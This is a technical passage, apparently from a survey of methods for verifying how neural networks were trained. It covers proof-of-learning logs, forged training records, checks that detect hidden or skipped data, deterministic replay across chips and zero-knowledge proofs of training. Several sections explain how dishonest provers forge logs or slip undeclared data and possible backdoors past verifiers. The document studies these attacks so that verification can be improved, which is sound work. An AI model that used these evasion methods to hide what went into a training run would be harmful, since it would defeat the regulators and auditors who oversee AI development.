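Experiments suggest that it is hard to forge a training path to stolen weights. The researchers took a forger's network, both untrained and after 200 epochs of training, and tried an update with each training example on its own. None of the updates brought the network closer to the stolen weights. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so reordering the data is unlikely to help either. When they optimised synthetic data to move the network towards the stolen weights, this tended to conflict with the normal training objective. When they let the forger manipulate the optimiser, which the protocol forbids, the distance to the stolen weights fell steadily but was still far from zero after as much computation as honest training takes.

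Fang and colleagues also derived a limit on how often honest training would use as little computation as a forger does. For example, if the computation used by honest runs has a standard deviation of 5% of its average, and a forger always uses half the average, honest training would produce its logs with that little computation at most 1% of the time. A verifier might be able to look for such rare logs, but Fang and colleagues do not say how it would recognise them.

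All the forgeries that have passed so far contain invalid steps and exploit either the check's error tolerance or its rule for selecting which steps to verify. No published attack has broken the assumption that forging a fully valid record takes at least as much computation as training. This is encouraging for ownership disputes, because a better check could catch the known forgeries.

### One set of weights, several valid logs

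The toy training run showed that an invented example can produce the same weights as a real one, a property called forgeability. An early commitment would have ruled out that substitute because it depended on the current weight, but other substitutes work at any weight.

In the same one-weight model, a batch with the examples (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 1, y = 4) has gradients w − 2 and w − 4, which average w − 3. A batch with two copies of (x = 1, y = 3) also gives w − 3, so both batches move the weight by the same amount, whatever the weight's value. A prover could train on the first batch and log the second, and the re-run would match exactly. An early commitment would not prevent this, because the prover can choose the substitute before training begins.

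Deep networks have no such easy exact substitutes, but a forger only needs to get within δ. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the split dataset, the same final weights had two logs that passed, one honest and one false, built from images that did not overlap. This gives a thief another way to claim a model, but it is more useful to a prover who did the training and wants to hide what went into it. That case is discussed later, with chip-logged weights.

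### Tolerances that shrink with the step

Zhang and colleagues suggested a looser tolerance early in training and a tighter one later, but noted that a forger could respond by placing the later checkpoints closer together. Fang and colleagues tie the tolerance to the update itself:

δ_t = α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where g is the logged update, g′ is the update the verifier obtains, and α is a constant. Taking smaller steps no longer helps a forger, because the tolerance shrinks with them.

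The rule also limits the angle between the two updates, which must be below 60 degrees when α = 1. In a space with 270,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost exactly at right angles, so a step in an arbitrary direction fails. In the tests, this tolerance rejected both the tiny-step forgery and Zhang and colleagues' Attack II. Honest training that moved slowly, with a learning rate 100 times smaller, still passed in all five runs. Nguyen and colleagues apply the same principle when they divide the reproduction error by the distance the weights moved.

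Fang and colleagues do not claim that the rule is optimal. The appropriate angle, like the appropriate distance, depends on the machine and the software library. A better tolerance also does not help catch false steps that the verifier never re-runs. Liu and Sharma address this with their compact fingerprints of the weights, which they design so that a forger who breaks the continuity of the log cannot confine the cheating to a few steps. This makes random sampling, which is weak against isolated false steps, much more effective.

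Fang and colleagues point out that the data hashes already in the log also make forgery more laborious. A forger has to prepare data in advance for all 78,000 of ResNet-20's training steps, instead of only for the 200 that the verifier re-runs when it checks one step per epoch. However, the hashes don't hinder forgers who use tiny-step logs, because those logs pass with random data.

### Judging a log by the data it implies

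Some designs avoid re-running the logged data. Yunpeng Liu and colleagues' *Provenance of Training without Training Data* (2023) judges a series of checkpoints by six statistical properties, assuming that a forger has little data and does not know the starting weights. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, dropped that assumption and saved checkpoints every five epochs instead of every epoch. Their forged log for a small network on CIFAR-10 matched the honest one on five of the properties. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, should be smaller in an honest log, but it was 0.021 in the honest log and 0.019 in the forgery. Chang and colleagues argue that a forger can carry out this attack with less computation than honest training, but they give no timing.

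Their own check is for a court or patent office that has to choose between rival claimants. It works in three stages:

1. The verifier checks the structure of each log and its starting weights.
2. It creates a small set of synthetic images on which training follows roughly the logged path.
3. It trains three new networks on those images and measures their accuracy on real test images. The claimant whose log leads to the highest accuracy wins.

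The reasoning is that an honest path carries more information about the real data than one that someone has steered towards stolen weights. Chang and colleagues tested four kinds of forgery. The table shows the accuracy obtained from the honest log divided by the accuracy from the most successful forgery, for different numbers of synthetic images. A ratio below 1 means the forgery gave higher accuracy than the honest log.

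| Network and images | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| Small network, CIFAR-100 | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

With the largest synthetic sets, the honest log always did better than the forged one, though in one case by only 7%. With 100 images, the forged log did better in four of the five cases tested. The margins grow with the size of the network and the difficulty of the data, which Chang and colleagues take as a good sign for commercial models. They have not applied the method to language models, which would require far more computation and for which most methods of making the synthetic data do not yet work.

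In most of the tests, the hardest forgery to detect used a training program that pulls the weights towards the stolen model. Jia and colleagues had ruled this out by accepting only known loss functions. Chang and colleagues let provers submit programs that the verifier can run but not easily inspect, so the verifier has to detect this forgery another way.

Chang and colleagues support the criterion with a theorem that relies heavily on its assumptions. One is that finding data for a chosen update always takes more computation than running the training step once, which is close to the assumption about computation that Fang and colleagues could not prove. The check also only ranks logs against each other. If a company presents one log to a regulator, there is no rival log to compare it with, and Chang and colleagues set no minimum accuracy that an honest log must reach.

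### Chained watermarks

*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the re-run with watermarks, which are bit patterns that the trainer hides in the weights and that anyone with the right key can extract. PoLO divides the training into shards of one or more epochs, and the trainer embeds a new watermark in each. The pattern comes from a hash of the shard's number, the previous shard's final weights, the trainer's identifier and a secret number from the verifier. To check a shard, the verifier requests the checkpoints at its beginning and end, works out which watermark should be there and counts the matching bits. The verifier also tests the model's accuracy on public data, but never sees the training data.

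Embedding PoLO's 512-bit watermarks added about 3% to the training time of AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues report that checking a PoLO proof takes 1.5% to 10% as long as checking an earlier proof-of-learning. But they compare it with a verifier that re-runs nearly all of the training, in one case 892 seconds of a 970-second run. Jia and colleagues' verifier can re-run as little as 0.26% of the training.

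Deng and colleagues report that forging a proof takes 1.1 to 4 times the resources needed to generate an honest one, though they also mention a case of nearly five times. These figures are for a forger who has all the checkpoints but not the keys, and who fine-tunes every weight to replace the watermarks. After this attack, between 64% and 98% of the original watermark bits still matched. A random pattern would match about half the bits, so 64% is not strong support for Deng and colleagues' description of the watermark as largely intact.

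A much faster forgery, which changes selected weights directly, took 11 to 345 seconds, compared with 991 to 25,443 seconds for honest proofs. It failed the performance test because the accuracy of the altered checkpoints fluctuated too much. The hash chain alone had not made forgery slow. The figure of 1.1 to 4 times therefore applies only to the forgery that kept the model accurate.

PoLO includes the trainer's identifier in the record, which proof-of-learning does only through a signature. Deng and colleagues point out that earlier protocols treat whoever presents the proof as the owner, which fails when someone outsources the training. When a model is sold, an additional watermark records the new owner's identifier. In the invented case, the chain would contain Birch's identifier, and Cedar's only if Cedar wanted its ownership on record. The chain doesn't show what data was used either,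 since Birch could embed perfect watermarks in a model trained on anything.

### When money is no object

Some protocols aim only to make cheating unprofitable, a goal known as incentive security. PoLO takes this approach in part, with a verifier that pays for each valid shard and for the final model's accuracy, and penalises failed proofs. Deng and colleagues assume a rational trainer who might exaggerate how much work was done but does not sabotage the training.

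The calculation behind such schemes is simple. Suppose a client pays a contractor R, the contractor can save c by faking some of the work, and the verifier catches a fake with probability p. A contractor who is caught loses the payment and owes a fine F. Cheating is unprofitable if

p × (R + F) > c

If R = 100, c = 80 and p = 0.1, the fine must exceed 700. If an undetected false log also protects a secret worth 10,000 to the sponsor, the fine must exceed 90,700. The fine falls on whoever signed the log. A front company with few assets cannot pay it, and a wealthy sponsor can reimburse a company that can.

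A sponsor with unlimited money can likewise ignore PoLO's factor of four, or any other result that only makes forgery more expensive. Chang and colleagues explicitly exclude such a forger. They note that a forger with no limit on effort would always succeed by searching through all possible logs, but consider this pointless when honest training would cost less. That is a fair assumption about a thief, but a sponsor trying to hide a training run may be willing to pay more than honest training costs.

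The repairs that would still matter are those that limit which logs can pass, however much the forger spends. Tolerances that shrink with the step size reject the known tiny-step forgeries at any budget. A larger budget also doesn't help a forger predict random draws made after the prover has committed to the log, provided the verifier keeps them secret until then. A commitment published before the run helps too, because the prover cannot pay to backdate it. None of these repairs makes forgery impossible, and a rich sponsor could avoid forgery altogether by paying for a second, honest run on data it is happy to show and presenting that log instead. The verifier would find nothing wrong with the log and would have to notice that it belongs to a different model.

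## Checking the record of a trainer with something to hide

Choi and colleagues devised proof-of-training-data for a prover who holds the genuine record of a run but wants to hide the data behind it. The prover has to show which data produced the weights, and gives the verifier the whole training transcript. A government that repeated every run in full would need as much computing as all the developers it supervises, so the verifier applies tests that need little computing to every segment and re-runs only the suspicious ones and a few others chosen at random.

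### A seed that depends on the data

Zhang and colleagues' forgeries with altered images work because the forger already knows the weights when it alters the images. Choi and colleagues rule out that order of events by computing the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

H is a hash function, d₁ to d_a are the examples, and ∘ means joining end to end. The last term, s_rand, is a 32-bit number that the prover picks so it can run several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The last examples in that order become the validation set, which the prover must not train on. A verifier can recompute all of this from the hashes of the examples, without the examples themselves.

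Changing one character of one example changes s, the starting weights and the entire training order. This also blocks the exact substitution described earlier, in which a prover trained the one-weight model on the outputs 2 and 4 but logged two outputs of 3. The false batch gives a different seed and therefore a different starting weight, so training from the log no longer produces the finished model. The prover could try values of s_rand until a single starting weight nearly matched, but this search is infeasible for a model with millions of weights.

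The defence does not hold for every model. A linear model, such as the toy one, ends near the same weights from any start if training goes on long enough. Choi and colleagues argue informally that deep networks are different, because their hidden units can swap places without changing what the network computes. A layer of ten units has 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. A random start is equally likely to lead to any of them, so a forger aiming at one set of weights would need an enormous number of attempts. Choi and colleagues assume, without proof, that the arrangements lie far apart.

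The seed also ties down only the declared data. A prover can follow the declared order faithfully and slip extra batches in between.

### What a checkpoint has just memorised

The tests rely on a habit of neural networks: they briefly do better on examples they have just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this for an example d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

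Suppose a checkpoint has an average validation loss of 3.2 and a loss of 2.9 on some example, so M is 0.3. If M for that example was 0.05 at the previous checkpoint, the rise of 0.25 suggests that the model trained on the example in between. One example is weak evidence, but a sample of examples can support two tests.

The first test checks the order of the data. The verifier samples perhaps 100 examples that the prover claims to have used in a segment, and counts those whose M rose by more than the median for all the training data. If the claim is false, each example has an even chance of being above the median, so 65 or more would be above it only about 0.2% of the time.

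The second test checks for data that the prover listed but did not train on. Skipped examples should behave like validation examples, since the model was trained on neither. About a tenth of them should therefore fall below the cutoff that marks the lowest tenth of validation examples by rise in M. If 4% of the claimed examples fall below that cutoff, the prover can have skipped at most about 40% of the claimed data (4% divided by 10%). The true share may be lower, because some examples used in training also fall below the cutoff.

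Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one), saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorisation of each segment of data was highest at the checkpoint right after it trained on that segment. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models for which EleutherAI, the developer, published the exact order of the training data. In the smallest Pythia model they tested, with 70 million weights, the effect faded towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low, but it remained clear in the largest, with 1 billion. This is encouraging for the larger models that regulators care about, though the evidence stops at 1 billion weights.

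Computing losses takes about a third as much compute as training on the same data. With a 1% sample and four sets of losses per segment, the tests take 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3%, of the compute used for training. This excludes re-running the segments that look suspicious. Fang and colleagues had exploited the verifier's limited compute, which lets it re-run only some of the updates. These tests take so little compute that the verifier can apply them to every segment, so a forger can't rely on its invented checkpoints going unexamined.

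### False transcripts that failed, and one that may pass

The tests on GPT-2 covered four ways of falsifying a transcript.

| False transcript | What Choi and colleagues did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined | Switched to a second run after the 9th checkpoint | The weights jumped, and memorisation of earlier segments stopped at the join |
| Invented checkpoints | Drew a straight line from the 5th checkpoint to the final weights | Validation loss looked normal, but memorisation of the listed data was missing |
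| Data left out | Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | A 1% sample was enough to tell even the 5% case from an honest segment |
| Data added | Added 50% more web text, or 5% of computer code, to one segment | Memorisation looked normal, but the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments |

Added data are the hardest to find because the verifier doesn't have the undeclared examples to test. It can only look for a segment where the weights moved too far and re-run it. A prover might remove an equal amount of declared data to keep the distance normal, but then the test for skipped data should detect the removal. If the prover instead adds a little data to every segment, no segment stands out, but re-running a few at random should still reveal the additions.

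Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape all of these checks. The smallest addition they tested, which they did detect, was code making up 5% of a segment, or about 25 million of its 490 million tokens. They warn that the method cannot find copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A prover might also make small direct edits to the weights, or temporarily lower the learning rate so that hidden data change the weights less. The method is therefore better at catching a prover who hides a large part of a run than one who hides a few documents.

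It also requires a good deal of trust in the verifier, who sees the data, weights and code. When a segment looks suspicious, the verifier has to re-run it and again allow for reproduction error.

### Making different chips agree

If a re-run gave exactly the logged weights, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes instead of weights. Tiny-step forgeries would then fail. But a re-run may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), gives the example of 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in that order in 32-bit arithmetic and then rounding to 16 bits gives 23.390625. Adding the 0.2 before the 13.16 gives 23.375. The two 32-bit sums differ by two millionths, but one lies exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers and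 the other just above, so they round in different directions.

The order also varies between types of chip, because the software divides large calculations to suit each chip's processing units and fast memory. Deterministic settings had helped Jia and colleagues only partly. Srivastava and colleagues used them and got identical results from repeated runs on one type of chip, but not across different types.

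"Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism" has the trainer and auditor calculate in 64 bits and round to 32 after each layer. Rounding alone erased most of the differences between chips, but occasionally two chips' results fell on either side of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and an auditor whose result is near the boundary copies that choice. With this log, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for a full training run of ResNet-50 and for further training of GPT-2. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times.

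Even after compression, the log takes 91 megabytes per step for ResNet-50, or about 7 terabytes for a run of 78,000 steps. The model's 23 million weights take 92 megabytes, so storing a full checkpoint at every step would take about as much space. The method saves much more for GPT-2, whose log takes 18 megabytes per step. Almost all of this storage is wasted, because the auditor needs only about 20 to 25 of the logged choices in each step, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

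A dishonest trainer could also choose its roundings to steer the model. Srivastava and colleagues think this would give the trainer little control, partly because so few corrections are needed. But 25 choices per step add up to almost 2 million over 78,000 steps. They argue more convincingly that any model the trainer could reach this way still comes from the declared data, and that rounding changes the weights much less than reordering the data does. In their tests, coarser rounding, to 27 bits or fewer, removed the need for corrections.

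*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a software library from Gensyn, a company that builds a market for machine-learning computation. RepOps makes every chip add in the same order, so no rounding log is necessary. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and the chip can still work on many entries at once as long as it adds up each one in a fixed sequence. With RepOps, training a language model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer than usual on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 374% longer on the smaller T4.

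Neither method is ready for a large commercial run. Both have so far worked only on single chips, and both groups leave training across several chips to future work. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic, while developers commonly train in lower precision to save memory.

### Finding the first disputed step

With exact replay, two parties can settle a disagreement about a long run by repeating a single step. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the auditor retrains the whole model and hashes its checkpoints into a tree, as the trainer did. If the root hashes differ, the two parties work down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree.

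The ResNet-50 run used 50,000 images in batches of 64 for 100 epochs, or about 78,000 steps. Suppose there is a hash for every step and the trainer secretly used different data at step 50,000. The parties agree on the starting weights and disagree on the final ones, and each round compares the hashes at the step halfway between the last known agreement and the first known disagreement.

| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Steps left to search |
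|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,000 | same | 39,000 |
| 2 | 58,500 | different | 19,500 |
| 3 | 48,750 | same | 9,750 |
| 4 | 53,625 | different | 4,875 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 16 | 49,999 | same | 2 |
| 17 | 50,000 | different | 1 |

Searching 78,000 steps takes 17 rounds of halving, because 16 rounds can cover at most 65,536. At 32 bytes per hash, the parties exchange about a kilobyte. A judge then loads the checkpoint from step 49,999, on which both sides agree, and repeats step 50,000 to see whose result is right.

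Arun and colleagues use fewer rounds and send more hashes in each. The trainers first compare widely spaced checkpoints, then repeat the disputed stretch of training and compare checkpoints that are closer together. With 20 checkpoints per level, a run of 78,000 steps needs four levels, and the trainers repeat about 5% of the training. At the disputed step, they compare hashes of individual operations, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee recomputes only the first operation whose hashes differ, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

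The procedure requires little computation from the judge, but the challenger has to repeat the entire run. Arun and colleagues designed it for a client who gives the same job to several contractors and gets the right result if at least one of them is honest. Cedar, the hidden sponsor in the invented case, could hire both contractors and have them report the same false result, and no dispute would arise. A regulator would have to supply an independent challenger with access to the data and enough chips to repeat the run. Otherwise, the regulator can replay a random sample of segments exactly, which removes the tolerance but may still miss isolated false segments.

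### A fingerprint at every step

Liu and Sharma avoid a full re-run by checking the updates during training. A small signing program runs alongside the trainer's software, adds each update to the signed chain of hashes described earlier, and repeats 1% of the updates. It replaces its signing key after every entry, so someone who obtains the new key can't rewrite the old entries.

The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, so a trainer can't insert an unrecorded update in between. The program uses a random number derived from the recorded results to choose which updates to repeat, so the trainer has to commit to each update before learning whether the program will repeat it.

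The fingerprint is a projection, a short list of weighted sums of the model's weights. For example, if a row has two weights, 1 and 2, the projection 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second gives 2.2. Changing only one weight changes the result, so a cheater who wants to keep it at 2.2 must change both, for example to 1.4 and 1.7. Liu and Sharma prove that if the projection has l sums per row, a change that leaves all of them the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. The projection is fast enough to compute at every step, and anyone with the finished model can compute it again and look for it in the record.

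In the test with a model of 2.02 billion weights on two H100 chips, the scheme used at most 1.11 times the memory and took up to 1.19 times as long. It detected poisoning with near certainty, whether the trainer added, substituted or omitted data. Liu and Sharma ran Choi and colleagues' method on the same task and found it unreliable at detecting added data, as its inventors had warned.

Their attacks were spread evenly over the run, which helps a verifier that samples steps. If the verifier repeats 1% of the steps and catches every false one it repeats, a record with k false steps passes with probability 0.99^k, which is 5% for 300 false steps and 82% for 20. At GPT-2's batch size in Choi and colleagues' experiments, 20 whole batches hold almost 10 million tokens. The fingerprints force a cheater to alter many weights, but those changes can come from a few steps, so data concentrated there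 remain hard to find. Repeating 10% of the steps would reduce the 82% to 12% but would require more computation.

The proof also guarantees less than the experiments show when a trainer tailors its changes to the projection. The scheme then relies on comparing one randomly chosen weight each time it repeats an update. If the hidden change affects a thousandth of the weights, the guaranteed chance of detection is one in 100,000 per step. Liu and Sharma tried to build tailored changes for a model with 100 million weights, and the fingerprint detected every altered model whose results they report. Ordinary training on undeclared data is unlikely to produce a change that fits the projection so exactly.

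The scheme makes three assumptions about the parties, and the first is the most questionable:

- The trainer can't take over the signing program. The program runs on the trainer's own computer, protected by obfuscation, which means scrambling the code so that people can't easily read or alter it. An attacker who extracted the key could sign an invented record.
- The trainer gets one registered attempt per run, and an aborted run counts as a failure. Otherwise it could restart until the random checks missed its false steps. Liu and Sharma say this would take 100 full runs on average, but by their own formula a cheater with 100 false steps would need about three.
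- The verifier sees the full starting weights and optimiser state, and the trainer has hidden nothing in them. For a model trained from scratch, Choi and colleagues' seed could supply those weights.

To test the obfuscation, Liu and Sharma gave the program to Kimi K3, an AI model, and asked it to forge a record. It failed after eight hours. They do not present this as a professional security audit, and it is little evidence that the obfuscation would withstand a state or a large company that could put a team of specialists on the task for months. They suggest replacing the obfuscated program with a cryptographic proof of its execution, but report no timings for that version. They mainly have academic leaderboards in mind, where obfuscation may be enough, but a sponsor with a valuable secret has far more reason to break it.

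### When the model writes its own training data

Developers now do much of their language model training with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or a person scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The training text for step 500 doesn't exist until the model has finished step 499, so nobody can hash it before the run.

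Choi and colleagues state that, for this reason, their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. They extend it to data that arrive in large batches by computing a new seed for each batch before training on it. That would fix the order of a batch of answers, but the prover would already know the current weights and could tailor the answers to them. The memorisation test would also need changes, because it relies on the loss on an example falling after training, whereas an update on a low-scoring answer raises it.

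A prover can still commit in advance to the prompts, the scoring program and the random numbers used to pick each token. Once these are fixed, the weights determine the answers, and a verifier can recompute them like any other part of the run. Exact replay is ideal, because one rounding difference can change a token and then the rest of the answer. Without exact replay, the verifier can take the logged answer and check each token given the ones before it.

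Groups that train models on computers contributed by strangers already do something similar. For *INTELLECT-2*, a model with 32 billion weights, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) had anonymous workers write the answers while trusted machines updated the weights. Workers also submit compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, taken every 32 tokens. A validator feeds the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is up to 100 times faster than writing it, and compares the values. *TOPLOC* (2025), which introduced these fingerprints, reports that they exposed every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. The fingerprints show which model processed the text but not how the worker chose the words, so the validator also looks for tokens the model would rarely pick. A formula based on the worker's address and the step number determines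 the prompts, so workers can't pick easy ones.

Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, check the choice of tokens directly. Their coordinator draws a secret number for each checkpoint, publishes a commitment to it, and sends the workers values derived from it. These values give every possible next token a random bonus. The worker adds the bonus to the model's score for each token and picks the highest total, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it. The trainer repeats the calculation and counts how often its picks match the worker's, only at positions where the model was not almost certain of the next token.

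The rates of agreement for five types of chip were within 0.0006 of one another. Workers who had compressed the model to 4 bits per weight agreed about 85% of the time, below the minimum of 90%. The rate of agreement was 97.9% in a run of 158 updates to a model with 9 billion weights, on 15.75 billion tokens from 161 accounts.

Both systems protect an honest trainer from dishonest workers. Using them against a dishonest trainer would require several changes. The verifier would have to supply the secret number, since a trainer could otherwise try many secrets and keep the one that produced the text it wanted. The 90% minimum would also be too low, because in an answer with 1,000 uncertain positions, a prover could replace up to 100 tokens with its own choices, provided none scored too far below the proper pick. Fanucci and El Hassani offer no general guarantee against a forger who stays within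 the limits.

A prover could also cheat by logging genuine answers with false scores, training the model towards a hidden goal on text that passes every check. For mathematics and programming, a verifier can run the scoring program again. It can't do this if people gave the scores or the answers depended on a live website. Jaghouar and colleagues check only that the reported scores lie within set bounds.

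Liu and Sharma's record could still cover the updates, because it commits to each batch just before the step that uses it. It would show which answers and scores went into an update, but not that the model generated the answers or that the scores were correct. No published system yet covers answers, scores and updates together when the trainer may be lying.

These runs also make it harder to say who did the training. According to Fanucci and El Hassani, writing answers in *INTELLECT-2* took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the weights. By Jia and colleagues' comparison with a car, most of that model would belong to the workers, who had no say in what it learned. The project's ledger lists the run's owner and each worker's contributions under cryptographic addresses. An auditor can therefore identify the owner's key, but needs other evidence to find out who holds it and who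 paid the workers.

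## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Every check described so far requires the prover to show the verifier some of its data or weights. A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the prover keep both secret. The prover publishes commitments to the dataset and the final weights, and a proof that running a declared training procedure on that dataset produces those weights. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass (which computes the gradients) and the weight update at every training step.

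A prover with a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing, and the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. The proof is usually also much shorter and faster to check than the calculation. But creating the proof takes hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as the training.

### Turning a step into equations

The proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. The prover therefore has to convert decimals into whole numbers and express the training step in additions and multiplications. In the first step of the toy run, the weight was 0.5, the example was x = 2 and y = 2, and the new weight was 0.7. Counted in tenths, the weight is W = 5 and the target is Y = 20, and the step becomes four equations:

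- prediction: P = W × x = 10
- error: E = P − Y = −10
- gradient: G = E × x = −20
- update: 10 × W′ = 10 × W − G = 70, so W′ = 7

The prover commits to all these numbers, including the intermediate ones, and proves without revealing them that they satisfy the equations. The toy run's second step ends at 0.83, which is not a whole number of tenths, so the prover would need either a finer scale or extra equations to show that it rounded correctly.

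Some operations in a neural network are harder to express this way. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the prover supply two extra values for each input Z. These are its absolute value Z′ and its sign S, which is 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. A correct ReLU then satisfies

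Z = Z′ × (2S − 1), A = Z′ × S, G_Z = G_A × S

where A is the output and G_A and G_Z are the gradients at the output and the input. If Z is −3, then Z′ is 3 and S is 0, so the output and the gradient passed back are both zero. The verifier can check all three equations at once by picking a random number r, multiplying the second equation by r and the third by r², and adding them to the first. If one of the three is false, the combined equation still holds for at most two values of r out of an enormous number.

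Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how the sumcheck protocol reduces a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds, so checking a million terms takes about 20 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the prover's answer halves what remains to be checked. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that every input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

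Because the equations have to hold exactly, there is no tolerance δ for a forger to exploit, as with exact replay.

### Folding the steps into one proof

A proof for a whole training run also has to show that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Kaizen that does this. After each step, the prover creates a proof that the step was correct and that a valid proof exists for all the earlier steps. The verifier needs only the last proof, and the prover doesn't have to set the length of the run in advance.

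Sun and colleagues combine steps differently, by stacking matrix products of the same shape from many layers and steps and proving them together. The prover can do this because, once it has committed to the values, it no longer has to process them in their original order. Stacking N products adds only about log N to the size of the proof, whereas N separate proofs would be N times as large as one.

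Folding saves the verifier's time but not the prover's. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) shows this for a small recurrent network, although its proofs cover running the network, not training it. Folding 64 steps took 59 seconds and folding 256 took about 210 seconds, while the finished proof is 1.4 kilobytes and takes 7.9 milliseconds to check. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that proving every training step requires work proportional to the number of steps, and look for another way to prove that a model was trained correctly.

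### What the proofs cost

The first practical systems covered logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Policharla (2024), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, summarises one that he built with Sanjam Garg and others in 2023. For a model trained on 4 gigabytes of data, the overhead of proving was about 4,000 times, and the proof was less than a tenth the size of the data.

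Also in 2023, Sun and colleagues reported proving each update of an eight-layer network with 10 million weights in less than a second, using a graphics chip. Kaizen took 15 minutes per step on VGG-11, an image classifier of about the same size, even though its batches held 16 images and Sun and colleagues' held 64. These times are hard to compare because the networks differ and Kaizen's time includes adding each step to a proof of the whole run. At 15 minutes per step, proving a run as long as Jia and colleagues' ResNet-20 run (78,000 steps) would take more than two years.

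Newer systems handle models with billions of weights, but only for fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves steps of LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves that a released model came from a public starting model through a declared procedure on committed data. The table gives its costs as listed by Xia and colleagues, and their own measurements of VeriLoRA for steps on 2,048 tokens. (Wang is an author of both of those papers.)

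| System | Model | Proving one step | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 10 million weights | under 1 s | – |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million weights | 15 min | 0.13 s for the whole run |
| *VeriLoRA* | 7 billion weights | 253 s | 40 s per step |
| *VeriLoRA* | 13 billion weights | 327 s | 47 s per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | size not reported | 17–31 s | under 0.2 s |

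Xia and colleagues give several reasons why these proofs are so computationally demanding. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use 256-bit ones. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. VeriLoRA allocates a total of 2.9 terabytes of memory for one step of the 7-billion-weight model, and it fits on a single chip only by processing one layer at a time.

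They put the slowdown for the 7-billion-weight model at about 11,100 times. This is hard to believe for a complete step, because it implies that an ordinary step takes only 23 milliseconds. By their own estimate, a forward pass alone requires about 10 trillion multiplications, which would take their A100 chip over 60 milliseconds at full speed. The slowdown of about 1,000 times that they cite from VeriLoRA's developers is more plausible. Even at that slowdown, checking the proof takes about 160 times as long as re-running the step, so a verifier who is allowed to see the data would do better to repeat it.

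Suppose a developer trains a model with 13 billion weights on a trillion tokens, or about 490 million sequences of 2,048 tokens. At 327 seconds per sequence, the proofs would take one chip about 5,000 years, or 10,000 chips six months. The training itself would take one chip roughly 20 years. At $2 per chip-hour, the proofs would cost about $89 million. The true cost would be higher, because VeriLoRA's time per sequence doesn't include proving updates to the weights that LoRA leaves frozen, which are nearly all of them.

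Proofs of training may come to require less computation. Xia and colleagues cite a company, Attestable, that claims to prove the output of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens per second on one chip. The figure comes from the company's blog, and it is for generating text, which, unlike training, involves no backward pass.

### A proposal for frontier pre-training

Existing systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. They use whole numbers on a fixed scale, whereas developers train in floating-point arithmetic, where each number has its own scale. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving the floating-point calculation itself, but only for parts of the run that an auditor selects.

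Before training, the developer publishes a single hash,

h = H(H(specification) ∘ R(dataset) ∘ R(W₀))

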